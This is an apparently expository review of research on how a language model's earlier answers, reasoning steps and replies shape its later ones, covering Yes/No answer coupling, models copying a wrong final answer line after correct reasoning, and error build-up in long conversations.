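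The control in Armstrong's study is weaker than it looks because removing a random direction is a smaller edit than removing g. On ordinary text, the activations of instruction-tuned models varied 1.8 to 63 times as much along g as along an average direction, and they vary about as much along a random direction as along an average one. A better control would remove a direction with as much variation as g but no connection to Yes and No.

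It is also unclear what the edit blocks. Armstrong removes g from the tokens of the second question as well as from the answer token. If g also represents a general tendency to say yes or no, the edit could interfere with the second answer directly. Removing g only at the answer token, in a single layer, left between 16% and 88% of the coupling. His explanation, that later tokens had already picked up part of the answer by that layer, is plausible, but the strongest result still comes from the broadest edit.

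### What differs between models

Armstrong finds that the shared direction matters in every model, but later tokens use it differently from model to model. He ranks the attention heads by how much they appear to contribute to the coupling, then copies the outputs of the top ten from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models and all three base models, these ten heads reproduced at least 100% of the coupling. The share can exceed 100% because some of the other heads push in the opposite direction. It was 41% to 79% in the instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only 28% and 40% in the two largest models. Ten random heads contributed at most 10%.

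The effect seems to depend on more heads in larger models. Part of the decline may come from using ten heads for every model, since ten is a smaller fraction of the heads in a larger model.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a more concentrated effect when the pressure came from a persuasive passage. They ran Llama-3 on the passage and restored the output of one component at a time to its value without the passage. Restoring a single head in layer 17 produced the strongest recovery. That head copies whichever answer option it attends to, and the passage redirects it to the wrong one. Their models chose between four lettered options, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the task rather than the source of the pressure.

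Instruction tuning also changed how the models used g. Armstrong added a fixed amount of g to the No conversation and recorded whether the second answer moved towards Yes or No. Since g points from No to Yes, one would expect the answer to move towards Yes. He counted a question as negative if the answer moved towards No on average.

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Negative questions |
|---|---|---|
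| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 96% |

The last three rows start from the same base model, but the two instruction-tuned versions differ greatly, so the details of the extra training must matter. With only three base models, the table can't show which details. In some other models, the share of negative questions also varied widely between sets of entities. For Gemma-2-9B, it averaged 33%, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

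### The same model under another system prompt

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 also changed most when Armstrong replaced the survey instruction with "You are a helpful assistant". The share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The ten heads that carried the coupling under the survey prompt contributed −70% of it under the new prompt, so they reduced the overall effect. The share was 18% with a survey prompt that used True and False instead of Yes and No, so the assumed role seems to matter more than the answer words.

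The other five models in this comparison were more stable. Their maps of which heads mattered correlated at 0.65 to 0.86 between the two prompts, and the top ten heads from the survey prompt still carried 52% to 88% of the coupling.

Kang saw a similar sensitivity in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. For one pair of questions, the chance that the two answers disagreed was almost the same in both orders when the model answered directly. When it played a survey respondent, the answers always disagreed in one order and never in the other. Kang's results come only from this model, and Armstrong's comparison suggests the model is unusual.

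A direction in the activations can also come to represent something different within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used the activations at the Yes or No token to fit a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. They then told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. After that, the false answers lay further along the "factual" direction than the true ones. In Armstrong's reversal, the similarity between commitment directions still predicted the coupling, with a correlation of 0.60, but the effect of those directions on the second answer changed. So a researcher can't assume that a direction found under one prompt does the same thing under another.

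### The cost of removing the direction

An edit that removed the coupling by making the model worse at everything would reveal little about stated answers. Armstrong therefore checks whether the edit changes how well the model predicts ordinary text, its accuracy on MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects), or its answers to the yes/no questions when he asks them alone.

He measures text prediction by perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Removing g at every token raised perplexity by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. The table shows the other five. In it, a standalone answer counts as unchanged if the model still preferred the same word.

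| Model | Rise in perplexity, every token edited | Rise in perplexity, first token left alone | Standalone answers unchanged, every token edited | Standalone answers unchanged, first token left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 72% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 30% | 91% |

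Most of the damage came from editing the first token of the text. Many models direct a large share of their attention to this token, whatever it is, and its activations can be extremely large. Researchers call it an attention sink. When Armstrong left the first token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models, and the edit still removed at least 86% of the coupling.

Changes in MMLU accuracy then ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 1.3. Gemma-2-27B had lost 23 points when he edited every token, but only 1.7 when he left the first one alone. These tests used 200 questions for each set of entities, so one question is worth half a point and the small differences mean little.

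Standalone answers are the most relevant check because no earlier answer can affect them. With the first token left alone, 16 models still preferred the same word on at least 90% of questions. Qwen2.5-0.5B did so on 78%, Qwen3-4B on 66% and Qwen3-1.7B on 60%. In these three models, g clearly affects yes/no answers in general. Even where the preferred word stayed the same, the log-odds moved by 0.2 to 5.6 on average. Removing g therefore does not completely isolate the earlier answer's influence, though it comes fairly close in most models.

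### When coupling is reasonable and when it is an error

Some coupling is desirable. Whether chess is a sport depends partly on the meaning of "sport", and a model that has adopted a broad meaning should keep it for the next question. Under the survey prompt, the model also simulates one respondent. Someone who calls most lawyers honest will probably call them trustworthy too, so the model should take the first answer into account.

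The argument is weaker for factual questions. The model's claim that a food is healthy adds no evidence about whether the food is sweet, since the model already had all the knowledge behind the claim. If the claim is wrong and still affects the next answer, one error has contributed to another.

Armstrong does not set a standard for how much coupling each pair should have, but his percentages rule out consistency as a full explanation in at least two models. Qwen3-0.6B seems mainly to repeat the first Yes or No, since all its pairs had positive coupling. These include pairs such as "Would you call a tomato a fruit?" followed by "Would you call a tomato a vegetable?", where a Yes to one should usually make a Yes to the other less likely.

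Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has the opposite problem under the survey prompt. Five of the six questions about social groups ask about favourable qualities: whether the group is honest, trustworthy, competent, respected, and cares about the public good. Pairs among these five make up about 17% of all pairs, and nearly all of them should have positive coupling. Only 12% of all this model's pairs did, so some of the pairs that should agree almost certainly had negative coupling, as would happen if calling a group honest made the model less likely to call it trustworthy.

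An experiment with unrelated items gives a clearer case of error. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 verdicts on other items. The earlier items had no bearing on the new one, yet the verdict differed from the fresh one in 15.3% of comparisons (29.3% for code review and 6.4% for meals). Each verdict was the most common of ten sampled answers, so chance accounts for some of these differences, and some may come from having any earlier conversation at all. Still, when a model grades many items, it is safer to start a new conversation for each.

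Models are also better at repeating an answer than at working out when consistency requires the opposite one. In the personality study *CAPE* (2025), models rated questionnaire statements in sequence. Their ratings were consistent for similar statements, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", but often inconsistent for statements that call for opposite ratings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". Even a perfectly consistent model can be wrong. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) treats consistency and agreement with reality as separate goals, and reports no effective method for achieving both.

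Removing all coupling would therefore also remove some useful behaviour. Armstrong did not test the edit on tasks that need consistency across turns, and he advises against deploying it without testing it on the specific task.

### How far the results carry over

The models never chose their first answers. Because they were often nearly certain, one of the two forced answers was usually one the model would hardly ever give. The coupling gives both answers equal weight, so it measures the effect an answer would have if it appeared, not how often order effects arise in normal use. Kang also forces both answers but weights each by its probability, which is closer to what a user would encounter.

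Forced answers may still be a reasonable substitute for generated ones. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation that another model had written, Gemma's activations changed much as they did when Gemma held a similar conversation itself. They compared long conversations about consciousness, so the result may not apply to a single Yes or No.

Armstrong also disabled the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. With a one-word answer and no reasoning, a model has little chance to detect that a forced answer is wrong or irrelevant. Graded answers and explanations might affect later answers differently from a bare Yes or No. Most of the results use the survey prompt, and Armstrong tested only six models on the assistant and True/False versions as well. The two largest models ran with compressed 4-bit weights, though five smaller models gave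 similar results with and without this compression.

The study is a recent single-author preprint. Its basic measurement of the coupling is simple and well controlled. The claims about a shared direction and the heads that use it depend on many more choices of layers, tokens and controls, so they need independent replication more than the coupling does.

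## Putting a wrong final answer after correct reasoning

The forced answers in Armstrong's study had no reasoning before them, but a written solution usually contains both the steps and a closing line with the result. The two normally agree, so researchers have to make them disagree to find out which one the model used for its final answer. The results also raise doubts about an older kind of test, in which the experimenter damages the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

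### Damaging the reasoning: the tests of 2023

Besides cutting chains of thought short, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into them. A second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, the first model continued the chain from there, and the researchers then asked it for its final answer. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, chose the option 4.67% in its closing line, and gave that option as its final answer.

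Lanham and colleagues scored each task from 0, if mistakes never change the answer, to 1, if they always do. Algebra word problems scored 0.52 and the easiest science questions 0.07. They took a changed answer as a sign that the model was probably not ignoring its reasoning, and suspected post-hoc reasoning if the answer stayed the same. They did not treat either result as conclusive, because they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

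In the television example, the model could have taken its final answer from the steps or from the closing line it had just written. Lanham and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model almost always states its answer in the last steps. The inserted mistake affected the answer, but perhaps only by changing that line.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, also from 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues applied both tests to reasoning split into sub-questions. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first generates sub-questions about when each band formed. In one version, it writes all the sub-questions and their answers in a single pass. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a fresh context and then combines the results.

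Inserting mistakes into the reasoning changed 9.6% of final answers with an ordinary chain of thought, 28.7% with single-pass decomposition and 33.6% with factored decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues concluded that models rely more on decomposed reasoning and that this reasoning is therefore more faithful. Accuracy fell from 86.0% with an ordinary chain of thought to 81.8% with factored decomposition.

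The closing line could explain part of this difference. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' examples, an ordinary chain ends by stating the answer, while a decomposition ends with the last sub-answer. After a mistake, a model writing an ordinary chain can still return to its first conclusion, state it in the closing line and repeat it as the final answer. The researchers did not test whether adding a stated conclusion to decompositions would shrink the gap.

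### One solution in five versions

Garcia directly tests the effect of a solution's closing line. Most of the experiments use GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems with written solutions. The model reads the problem and a solution, then gives its answer. To corrupt part of a solution, Garcia swaps the arithmetic operations and adds one to the numbers.

The table shows the versions for an invented problem. A baker makes 6 trays of 8 rolls, drops 3 rolls and sells 20. How much money will the remaining rolls bring in at $2 each? In every version, the first steps are 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45 and 45 − 20 = 25.

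| Version (invented example) | Last step | Answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 25 × 2 = 50 | The answer is 50. |
| Answer line removed | 25 × 2 = 50 | none |
| Conflicting chain | 25 × 2 = 50 | The answer is 56. |
| End corrupted | 26 ÷ 3 = 51 | The answer is 51. |
| End corrupted, answer line removed | 26 ÷ 3 = 51 | none |

Sensitivity to corruption at the end is accuracy with an intact ending minus accuracy with a corrupted one. Garcia measures it with and without the answer line. When the line is removed, sensitivity should stay high if the model relies on the last steps, but drop sharply if it relies only on the answer line.

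### Removing the answer line

With the answer line in place, corrupting the final third of the solution cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%. Corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect. Without the answer line, corrupting the final third cut accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Removing the answer line thus reduced the drop from 76 points to 4, a factor of 19.

The exact factor is uncertain because the smaller drop, which is the divisor, is close to zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points, which alone would allow factors from about 11 to 95. Garcia is also inconsistent about whether another sentence replaced the answer line in this test. Still, the difference between a 76-point drop and a 4-point drop is hard to explain without the answer line.

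With the final answer line removed, the model was still 96% accurate, because the steps led to the answer. Fan and colleagues likewise found that deleting only the old final answer changed little when the old reasoning stayed in the text. Even after Garcia corrupted the end of the stripped solutions, the model got 92% right, so it did not just copy the last number it saw. It probably worked out the ending again from the earlier steps.

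For Qwen 2.5-7B, Garcia reports that sensitivity fell by a factor of 9.3, but only on the 76 of 300 problems that the model solved both with and without the answer line. On these problems, corrupting the end of the solution lowered accuracy by 97.4 percentage points with the line and 10.5 without it. Across all 300 problems, the two sensitivities are hard to compare because of the drop in accuracy described earlier, from 61% to 27%. Corrupting the end of the stripped solutions even raised accuracy to 39%.

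Sign errors are a more likely cause of the low accuracy than Garcia's explanation, that many answers depend on the line. In a separate test without the answer line, the same model scored 32% under strict marking and 99% when Garcia ignored the sign. Even with the line in place, strict marking gave only 66%, close to the 61% here, which suggests that the ablation counted sign errors as wrong answers. If so, the 76 problems may be mostly those on which the model happened to get the sign right.

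The results for other models are mixed:

- For Qwen 2.5-14B, sensitivity fell from 17 points to 2, or by a factor of 8.5.
- A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that model's written reasoning) read solutions to competition mathematics. Its sensitivity fell from 63 points to 3.
- Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode on, did not react to a corrupted ending at all when the answer line was present. Without the line, it lost 8 of 299 problems. Garcia counts this as support, although removing the line slightly increased the sensitivity.
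- Garcia concludes that the effect vanishes in Qwen 2.5-32B, but reports its sensitivity only without the answer line. Most of the smaller models barely reacted in that condition either.

### Following a wrong answer line

The conflicting chain also tests whether a model relies on its stated answer, but it replaces the correct final answer with a wrong one and keeps the correct reasoning. The table gives Garcia's results for nine models. "Strong" marks a more forceful wording of the wrong answer.

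| Model | Wrong line | Accuracy, correct line | Accuracy, wrong line | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Strong | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Strong | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Strong | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Strong | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Plain | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | Strong | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | Strong | 100% | 52% | 48% |
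| Phi-4 (14B) | Plain | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Plain | 96% | 94% | 1% |

Garcia summarises these results as follow rates of 63% to 100% at 3 to 7 billion parameters, 30% for Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. This exaggerates the effect of size, because most of the small models were given the stronger line, but Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5-32B were not. With the plain line throughout, the follow rate in the Qwen 2.5 family still fell steeply, from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. But size is not the only influence. At 14 billion parameters, follow rates range from 6% to 48% across families, partly because of the wording.

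The 100% follow rate for Qwen 2.5-7B also depends on how Garcia marks the answers. The model often wrote the wrong number with a minus sign, for example −520 when the line had 520, and Garcia counts this as following. Under strict marking the follow rate is 30%, but the model never gave the correct answer.

Garcia compares the follow rate with the model's accuracy when it sees only the question, which measures something else. A better baseline is Garcia's control that replaced the wrong line with a sentence containing no answer. The model then gave the wrong number in 0 of 100 cases, so the wrong line accounts for nearly all of the follow rate.

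The larger model, Qwen 2.5-32B, was using the correct steps in the solutions. It got 30% of the problems right from the question alone. On the 70 problems it couldn't solve that way, it still got 93% right when the solution ended with a wrong answer, and it repeated that answer in only 1.4% of cases.

Instruction tuning doesn't seem to cause models to follow the wrong answer. The base version of Qwen 2.5-7B followed the plain wrong-answer line in 90% of cases, compared with 59% for the instruction-tuned version. The effect also occurs when answers aren't numbers. On 150 commonsense questions with answers such as "grateful", Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong conclusion in 76% of cases and Qwen 2.5-7B in 66%.

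The position of the wrong answer greatly affects how often a model follows it. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B's follow rate fell from 59% to 2%.

### Crossing the steps with the answer line

A conflicting chain combines correct reasoning steps with a wrong final answer. Garcia also tests wrong steps with a correct final answer, so the experiment covers all four combinations of right and wrong steps and answers. Comparing them shows how much each part contributes when the other is right and when it is wrong.

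| Steps | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5-3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

If the models used only the steps, accuracy would be high in the first and third rows; if they used only the answer line, it would be high in the first and second. The results are much closer to the second pattern. Wrong steps lowered accuracy by at most 5 points when the answer line was correct, while a wrong answer line lowered it by at least 60 points when the steps were correct.

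Garcia's figure of 1 to 5 points for the effect of the steps holds only when the line is correct. When the line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. They also lower the follow rate, from 95% to 56% in the smaller model and from 92% to 65% in the larger one. Both models therefore detect the conflict in a substantial minority of cases and answer according to the steps.

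### Adding an answer line to solutions without one

Garcia tested adding an answer line, rather than removing one, on 60 synthetic problems whose solutions never state the answer. Given the solution without an answer line, the model solved 17% of the problems, compared with 8% from the question alone. Adding a correct line raised accuracy to 57%. Adding a wrong line reduced it to zero, and the model gave the answer in that line in 62% of cases.

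The model repeated a wrong answer line about as often as a correct one. This is only weak evidence that the line overrides reasoning, because the model rarely reached the correct answer from the steps alone. Garcia concludes from the two tests that the answer line is necessary and sufficient for the effect. The line is not necessary for a correct answer, since Qwen 2.5-3B solved 96% of the school problems without one.

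The effect of having no answer line is clearer in a stronger model, Phi-3-mini. With full solutions, it solved 80% of the synthetic problems. Corrupting the first third of each solution, which defines the quantities used in later steps, reduced this to 3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70%. On the school problems, where the solutions ended with the answer, the model was most sensitive to corruption at the end. The two sets differ in more than the answer line, but the reversal shows that a corruption test can detect dependence on early steps.

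### Three controls

From these results, Garcia derives three controls for any study that corrupts reasoning:

1. Ask each question without the reasoning, to check that the model needs it.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three.

If the reasoning has an answer line, Garcia recommends repeating the study without that line and checking whether the position most sensitive to corruption changes. For Qwen 2.5-3B, that position moved from the end to the middle, where corruption lowered performance by 6 points.

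Garcia presents this change as a re-analysis of Lanham and colleagues' method. Lanham and colleagues let the model rewrite everything after an inserted mistake, so the mistake could carry through to the answer line. But Garcia leaves the rest of the solution unchanged, so an intact answer line can hide the effect of a corrupted step. Lanham and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions rather than GSM8K.

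The criticism applies better to their truncation test. On the algebra problems, the model rarely gave its original answer before it had seen the last two sentences, which usually contain the answer, so part of the effect they attributed to the reasoning could come from the answer line alone. The answer line doesn't explain the results on the science questions, where the model's answer stayed the same without it.

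### Copying the last number

In solutions like the baker's, deleting the answer line leaves the result in the last step (25 × 2 = 50), so a model can find the answer without calculating anything. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, avoids this by cutting off the solution before the correct number first appears. Liu tests smaller models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on solutions to GSM8K problems that each model could solve.

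| What the model reads after the question | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct steps, wrong number in place of the answer | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Correct steps, cut before the answer appears | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| The same, with a closing sentence that has no number | 46% | 20% | 21% |
| Wrong numbers everywhere except the answer | 100% | 99% | 58% |

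The last row comes from slightly larger sets of problems. Gemma reached only 60% even with an intact solution, because the test format suited it badly.

For Qwen and Llama, the correct final number was enough for nearly perfect accuracy, even if every other number was wrong. A wrong final number made the correct steps almost useless. Qwen scored 32 points higher when Liu cut the text off than when the text ended with a wrong number, so it could sometimes finish the calculation but didn't when the text contained a number to copy. About three quarters of the problems that the models could finish needed only one more operation.

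When Garcia removed the answer line from the solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 96% of the problems, but it may often have read the result from the last step. The 40% for Liu's Qwen model, which is half the size, is a better guide to how well a small model continues a calculation.

How often the models copy a wrong number at the end depends on the words around it. Liu appended a wrong number to complete solutions and varied the wording. Qwen copied the number in 89% of cases after "the answer is", 77% after words like "actually it should be", 45% when it stood alone and 21% when it appeared as a note. Llama showed a similar pattern. An answer therefore needs both the right position and the right wording to have its full effect, which fits Garcia's result for the header.

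Liu also looks at solutions that the models wrote freely. When a model got a problem wrong, its final answer matched the last number in its own reasoning in 91% to 96% of cases. Liu takes this as evidence of copying, arguing that a model that really calculated would spread its errors over other numbers. But a model that miscalculates also ends with the wrong result and reports it. The match therefore can't distinguish copying from calculation, and the real evidence comes from the edited solutions.

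Garcia and Liu report different results for larger models. Qwen2.5-7B copied Liu's appended number in only about 10% of cases but followed Garcia's wrong answer line in 59% to 100%. Liu adds the number after the correct answer, whereas Garcia replaces the answer line, leaving no other stated answer. A 7-billion-parameter model may be good at choosing between two stated answers but poor at rejecting a wrong one when it is the only one given. Liu's smaller Qwen and Llama models copied the appended number in 87% to 95% of cases, so size clearly matters when the correct answer stays in the text. These smaller models copied a wrong number about as often (91% to 92%) when it replaced the correct answer, so the difference between the versions may matter only for larger models. Running both versions on the same 7-billion-parameter model would test this.

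### Harder questions and larger models

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* that larger models still need a stated answer when the questions are hard for them, though Garcia's results might suggest otherwise. They used 158 Chinese puzzles, made by subtly changing familiar questions so that a memorised solution gives the wrong answer. In one, the model must say whether removing a side of a square changes its number of corners.

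The researchers first gave each model the question with the correct answer and collected the reasoning it wrote. Then they put this reasoning into new prompts and hid the answer to different degrees. They ran all the tests on five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| What the prompt contains besides the question | Average accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 89.5% |
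| Reasoning that contains the answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.8% |
| Reasoning without any sentence that reveals the answer | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 28.6% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models anchor on answers more than on reasoning, and report a drop of 26.9 points when the answer is masked. That figure compares ten models that saw the bare answer with five that saw the masked reasoning. The second and third rows are a better comparison because they use the same models and reasoning, and they show a drop of 19 points when the answer is masked.

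The reasoning helped too, raising accuracy by 18 points over the question alone even without any sentence that revealed the answer. The answer's large effect isn't surprising. The models solved fewer than a third of these puzzles on their own, so a correct answer gave them information they didn't have.

Problem difficulty probably explains most of the difference from Garcia's largest model. That model, Qwen 2.5-32B, solved all 100 school problems from the steps without an answer line. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, dropped from 82% to 58% on the puzzles when Wu and colleagues masked the answer. The two studies also removed different amounts of text, since Wu and colleagues masked every occurrence of the answer and Garcia removed only the closing line. Garcia did not test models above 32 billion parameters, so the decline in how often models follow wrong answer lines may not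 continue on problems that are hard for the largest models.

### Reading a finished chain and writing one

In all the main experiments, the model reads a finished solution, but it could treat the text differently while writing one. To test this, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write solutions to 200 problems, interrupted it after each step and asked for the answer.

| Interrupted after | Qwen 2.5-3B correct | Qwen 2.5-7B correct |
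|---|---|---|
| The question | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| The full solution | 56% | 49% |

Garcia also computes an early commitment ratio, the share of correct final answers that the model could already give after the first step. The ratio was 3.5% for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger one. Both models needed most of their steps to reach the answer.

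The smaller model, Qwen 2.5-3B, nevertheless usually followed a wrong final line, even after correct steps it had written itself. Garcia took 147 of the model's own solutions that led to the correct answer and changed the closing line. The model followed the wrong line in 69% of cases, about as often as after solutions from the benchmark (63%).

These results are compatible. The model uses the steps to produce the answer line as it writes. When it rereads the text, the line summarizes the steps, so copying it takes little computation and normally gives the right result. Copying goes wrong only when the line and the steps disagree. A high follow rate therefore doesn't mean that the steps were useless when the model wrote them.

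The early commitment ratio counts only correct answers, so it would miss a model that settled on a wrong answer at once and never changed it. It also records only what the model writes when interrupted, and the activations may already favour an answer that the model doesn't yet write. In Cox and colleagues' two-option tasks, activations from before the reasoning often predicted the final answer.

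The type of task could account for this difference. Kudo and colleagues (2026) also find that models compute the answers to multi-step arithmetic problems during the chain of thought. A model can lean towards yes or no as soon as it has read a question, but it can rarely guess the result of a calculation with four or five steps.

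## Replacing earlier replies in a long conversation with neutral text

By the end of a long conversation, a model's input may include dozens of its own earlier replies. If one wrong reply makes another more likely, errors could build up until nearly every answer is wrong. A preregistered experiment published on the forum LessWrong tested GPT-3.5 for such "incorrectness cascades". The model answered easy two-option questions, such as whether apples are red or blue, after being shown up to ten earlier questions with wrong answers.

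The first report found that earlier wrong answers had almost no effect, but only because of a bug. *i was wrong simulator theory is real* explains that the code had sent those answers as system messages, which usually contain a developer's instructions, instead of as the model's own turns. In those runs, the model was wrong less than 15% of the time unless the prompt told it to answer incorrectly. After the bug was fixed, one or two wrong answers still made almost no difference under most prompts, but the error rate rose steadily as more were added, reaching about 60% after ten. When the prompt told the model to be consistent with its previous answers, the error rate reached about 90% after only four.

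The bug accidentally provided a control. Both versions contained the same kind of wrong answers, but these had a far larger effect in the model's own turns. However, the experiment had no condition with a record of correct answers, so part of the rise could come from the longer conversation. The questions were also so easy that ten wrong answers look deliberate, and the model may have inferred that it was supposed to answer incorrectly.

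Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy from the effect of conversation length. The models they tested kept a running total. In each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number in a list and add it to the total. The researchers wrote the earlier totals themselves, so they could choose how many were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even to a wrong total.

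With an error-free record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the record rose, so the errors lowered accuracy beyond any effect of length. But Qwen3 models with thinking mode on had stable accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the text helps. For models without thinking, removing earlier turns reduced the effect of the errors.

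A model can also recognise an error and still perform worse because of it. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models read a wrong draft solution to a puzzle in which they had to make 24 from a set of numbers. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, its accuracy was far lower than without a draft. Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft.

Earlier wrong replies can also make a model fail on questions it normally answers correctly. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on each problem with and without earlier wrong replies in the text. For Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between the two was 0.30 after two wrong replies. After ten it was about zero, so the model's normal accuracy on a problem no longer predicted its accuracy after the wrong replies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on different problems, the correlation was 0.73 after two wrong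 replies.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Errors that an experimenter writes may differ from those a model makes in normal use, so Li and colleagues start from conversations in which the model wrote all the replies. They use a method from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which splits ordinary test questions into pieces. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn.

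In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. The user first asks only how long it will take until Jay is ready, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. A model that answers once it knows the rate and the target will say 3 hours. When it learns about the melting, it has to change its answer to 5 hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

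Across 15 models, average performance fell from about 90% when models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. Laban and colleagues name several causes, including that models answer too early and then rely too much on those answers.

Li and colleagues test how a model's earlier replies influence its last one, using five models and six kinds of task. They first let each conversation run normally. Then they keep the user's messages, replace every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and have the model write the last reply again. In the snowball problem, the model would still see all the information, but not its earlier answer of 3 hours.

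This edit removes much more than the single-answer edits to the latitude questions did. A reply can contain an answer, reasoning, a draft of some code or a question to the user, and the edit removes all of these at once. The experiment can therefore show that earlier replies matter, but not which part of them matters.

### Replacing every reply

Replacing the models' earlier replies with neutral text raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 2,973 conversations. Receiving the tasks in pieces had lowered scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, so the replacement recovered only a small part of the loss. The results also varied widely around the average.

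| Conversations | Change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.027 | 0.013 to 0.041 |
| Actions (writing function calls) | +0.223 | 0.181 to 0.265 |
| Database (writing SQL queries) | +0.036 | −0.007 to 0.080 |
| Code (writing Python functions) | −0.133 | −0.180 to −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 | −0.186 to −0.111 |

The overall average gives every combination of model and task equal weight. Without the Actions task, the average would be about −0.01, so the benefit depends on one of the six tasks. Without DeepSeek V3.2, the only model that did worse overall, it would be about +0.07. Scores on Code probably fell because earlier replies contain usable drafts, and without them the model must write the code again from scattered requirements.

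On the four tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). Comparing these percentages exaggerates the benefit because there were far fewer failures to begin with. If the earlier replies had no influence, having the model answer again would produce about as many changes in each direction by chance. The net gain of 108 successes is therefore better evidence of an effect than the 303 failures that became successes.

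The true benefit of replacing earlier replies may be somewhat larger than the measured one. In Laban and colleagues' simulation, a conversation ends as soon as the model gives a correct answer, so the original run can include several attempts, while the edited copy gets only one. If Li and colleagues kept this rule, the comparison favours the original replies.

On 264 conversations, Li and colleagues compared a single "Acknowledged" with their length-matched placeholder, which repeats the word. The short version raised the score by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. The difference has a 95% interval of −0.039 to 0.035, so shorter text is unlikely to explain much of the gain. These conversations are a sample from the full set, so the gains differ from the 0.027 above.

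A long string of "Acknowledged" is strange text, and the repetition could itself affect the model. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, instead used unrelated Wikipedia passages and code as filler. They began with 96 cases in which an automated judge had found GPT-5.2 wrongly carrying over something from an earlier reply. When they replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length, the judge found no such errors. This is a weak test because a model is unlikely to carry over content that is no longer in its context. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies being garbage, so even irrelevant filler can affect what a model writes.

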